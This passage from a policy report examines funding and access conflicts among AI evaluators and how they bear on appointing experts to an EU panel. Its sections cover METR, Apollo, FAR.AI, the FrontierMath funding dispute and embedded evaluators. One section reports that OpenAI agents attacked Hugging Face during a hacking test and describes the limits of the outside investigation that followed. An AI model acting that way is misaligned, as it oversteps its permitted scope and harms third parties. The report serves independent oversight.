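Evaluators disagree about whether to charge developers. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described an earlier, looser rule that allowed donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding.

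Apollo Research, whose co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the EU panel, generally asks for a market-rate fee. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators need fair pay if their field is to grow into an established industry. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, also charges, because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies, but it limits how much of its income can come from them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so taxpayers pay for its work.

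| Evaluator | Money from developers | Access | Other safeguards or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free credits and access to models from several developers | Discloses conflicts it can't remove; receives money from the UK institute and the EU's AI Office |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that never depend on the result | Agreed with each developer | Takes no other grants or investments from companies it tests; staff with a financial interest step aside |
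| FAR.AI | Market rates where practical, up to 10% of annual revenue | Often under confidentiality agreements that prevent comment on unreleased models | Keeps its freedom to comment on released models; discloses the share of revenue from developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public budget | Voluntary agreements with developers | Helps to fund METR |

A cap like the one in FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* would address the funding conflict at Marta's employer, which gets a third of its budget from one developer. FAR.AI also counts money from charities acting on a developer's behalf, which closes a loophole. But a cap on revenue may not cover free credits, and it can't account for how much an evaluator's reputation depends on early access to the next model.

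METR's refusal of fees removes one motive for leniency, but METR still depends on developers for credits and access to their models. The credits may matter less than the access, which METR could not buy if a developer refused to share a model. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so it could have bought $600,000 of credits if it had to.

Even the UK institute relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* confirms this for the company's own agreement with the institute. The institute could therefore lose early access, though not its budget, if it criticized a company harshly.

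Apollo Research's policy addresses the problems of a paid contractor more fully than METR's needs to, but the company now also has an interest in safety products. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a team to build such products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. The company's staff would therefore have a stake in whether a panel recommended such monitoring, even if no developer were involved.

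### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but this became public only on 20 December, when the company announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Some contributors then said they had not known about OpenAI's role.

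Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch AI's contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which differed from the version OpenAI had tested, and got a score of about 10%. Epoch also used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time. Outsiders could not tell how much each difference contributed to the gap between the two scores, which is a good reason for someone other than the funder to hold the answers.

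Epoch AI promised to give future contributors clearer information at the outset about funding and access to data. It published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and promised to withhold the solutions to some problems from the company. Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists donations of $70,000 or more, including about $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A donor list is useful, but it need not include payments for commissioned work, such as OpenAI's.

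The case also shows that declarations of interests can miss ties that experts don't know they have. A mathematician who wrote problems for FrontierMath in the autumn of 2024 could have honestly declared that she had never worked on anything for OpenAI. A panel that wants experts without industry ties therefore depends on intermediaries to disclose who is paying them. A contract that forbids an evaluator to name its client should count against the evaluator's staff when they apply to a panel, at least until the client's name is public.

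### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

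OpenAI granted the investigators access and chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The investigators were not to assess the company's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a broader pattern, although a regulator would want to know about all three. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

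METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits. The credits were worth less than 1% of the money METR had recently raised, so losing them would not have hurt it much. METR could not, however, have bought the records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had partial control over publication. It could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work, and it limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. But they could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that, except where noted, it had not.

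Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Evaluators rarely describe this pressure so frankly, and a declaration of fees would not have revealed it. Readers still can't tell what a team without such worries would have written differently.

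Access improved as the work went on. The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators checked its completeness by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI probably would not have helped them do that if it had only wanted a favourable report, though it had already kept the most awkward questions off the list.

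Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a repost of the report on the online forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether to call the investigation independent. One argued that no other industry would, since OpenAI could edit the report and withhold future access. He praised the investigators but blamed the terms they worked under. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data.

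The investigation also shows why hands-on experience matters. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a project stage. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An academic with only the messages might have made the same mistake and had nobody to ask.

Publishing the report, however, gave outsiders much of what the investigators had learned. A panel can now use a detailed account of the attack without appointing anyone who worked at OpenAI's offices, and it could call the three as witnesses to learn the rest. The expertise a panel needs among its members therefore depends partly on what testers are allowed to publish.

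### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. As of October, nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

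Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the firm's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and talking to staff. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

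Accenture already had a large stake in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. A severe finding could make Claude harder for Accenture to sell. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

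OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that remain internal.

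Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

The published terms for Apollo Research are in one respect better than METR's were in August. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research may explain how a removal affects what readers can judge. The terms are restrictive in another respect, because Apollo Research needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before it publishes anything it learns from talking to employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research may say so. An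 evaluator who hears from three engineers that a safety check was skipped might therefore be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the terms could still improve.

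Developers also decide which of their employees may speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees who read about the dismissals may be more careful about what they tell an embedded evaluator.

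The pledges give more outsiders direct knowledge of how developers work, but those outsiders acquire ties in the process. The pool of outside evaluators was already small. METR's website names 25 technical staff besides its leadership, and in 2026 METR also tested both companies' internal monitoring systems and reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. If the best evaluators all spend the next year inside developers, a panel that insists on experts without ties will have fewer to choose from, although the evaluators' published reports may make up for some of the loss.

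### Ways to widen the supply

A government institute can train people to test frontier models without taking a developer's money. Its staff would have a tie to a government, which matters less for a panel judging a company than for one judging that government's policy. But public bodies sometimes use outside firms for testing, and those firms may have industry ties. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside firm to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that Scale AI's main business was supplying training data for AI, and that companies could decide whether to share their results with the institute.

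Governments could instead pay private evaluators. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that METR's recruitment depended partly on fundraising because AI companies offered such high pay. Public money would help most at smaller organisations that can't raise $71 million from donors. But it can also create conflicts of interest for the EU panel. METR already has a contract to advise the AI Office on loss of control, so a METR employee on the panel could be assessing methods that her employer had helped the Office to develop.

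If the law gives a tester access, the developer can't punish a harsh report by refusing to renew that access. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models under the AI Act would gain the kind of experience Zenner wants without needing a contract from a developer. The Act helps much less with ordinary testing before release. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the meaning of that word open. Specifying a minimum testing period, a minimum amount of computing power and access to a version of the model without safeguards would probably do more for independence than adding another question to the declaration form.

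Even a legal right of access would leave evaluators somewhat dependent on developers. An evaluator who tests one model for the Commission may want voluntary access to the next, and a developer can technically comply with a request while answering questions slowly. METR has called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a public authority chose the investigators and set the questions, the company's goodwill would matter far less than it did in August.

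A cheaper option is to require a pause between an expert's last testing contract and their appointment. With a six-month pause, Ines would have become eligible for the EU panel almost exactly when the Commission appointed it, while a 12-month pause would have kept her out. But good testers have a steady stream of contracts, so a pause excludes them unless they give up work for a panel seat they may not get. A short public fellowship could pay them in the meantime, perhaps to work at a testing institute, which would also keep their knowledge current.

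Waiting periods would work better with regular recruitment. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Commission to hold a new call for applications whenever it replaced a dismissed member, because people who were busy during the first call might now be available. A tester could then finish a contract, wait and apply, without relying on the timing of the two-year cycle.

Researchers who test released models without asking the developer risk losing their accounts or being sued if they break the terms of use. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith testers from these consequences. Software companies have long offered similar protection to people who report security flaws.

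This would help ICCL's publicly funded academics more than any other measure, because they could build a record of serious testing while agreeing only to an account's standard terms. It would not get them into a model before its release, let them see a developer's internal controls, or keep them in universities. One of the workshop's speakers, Nicholas Carlini, worked at Google DeepMind. He had found ways to make models reveal personal data from their training and to steal parts of a commercial model.
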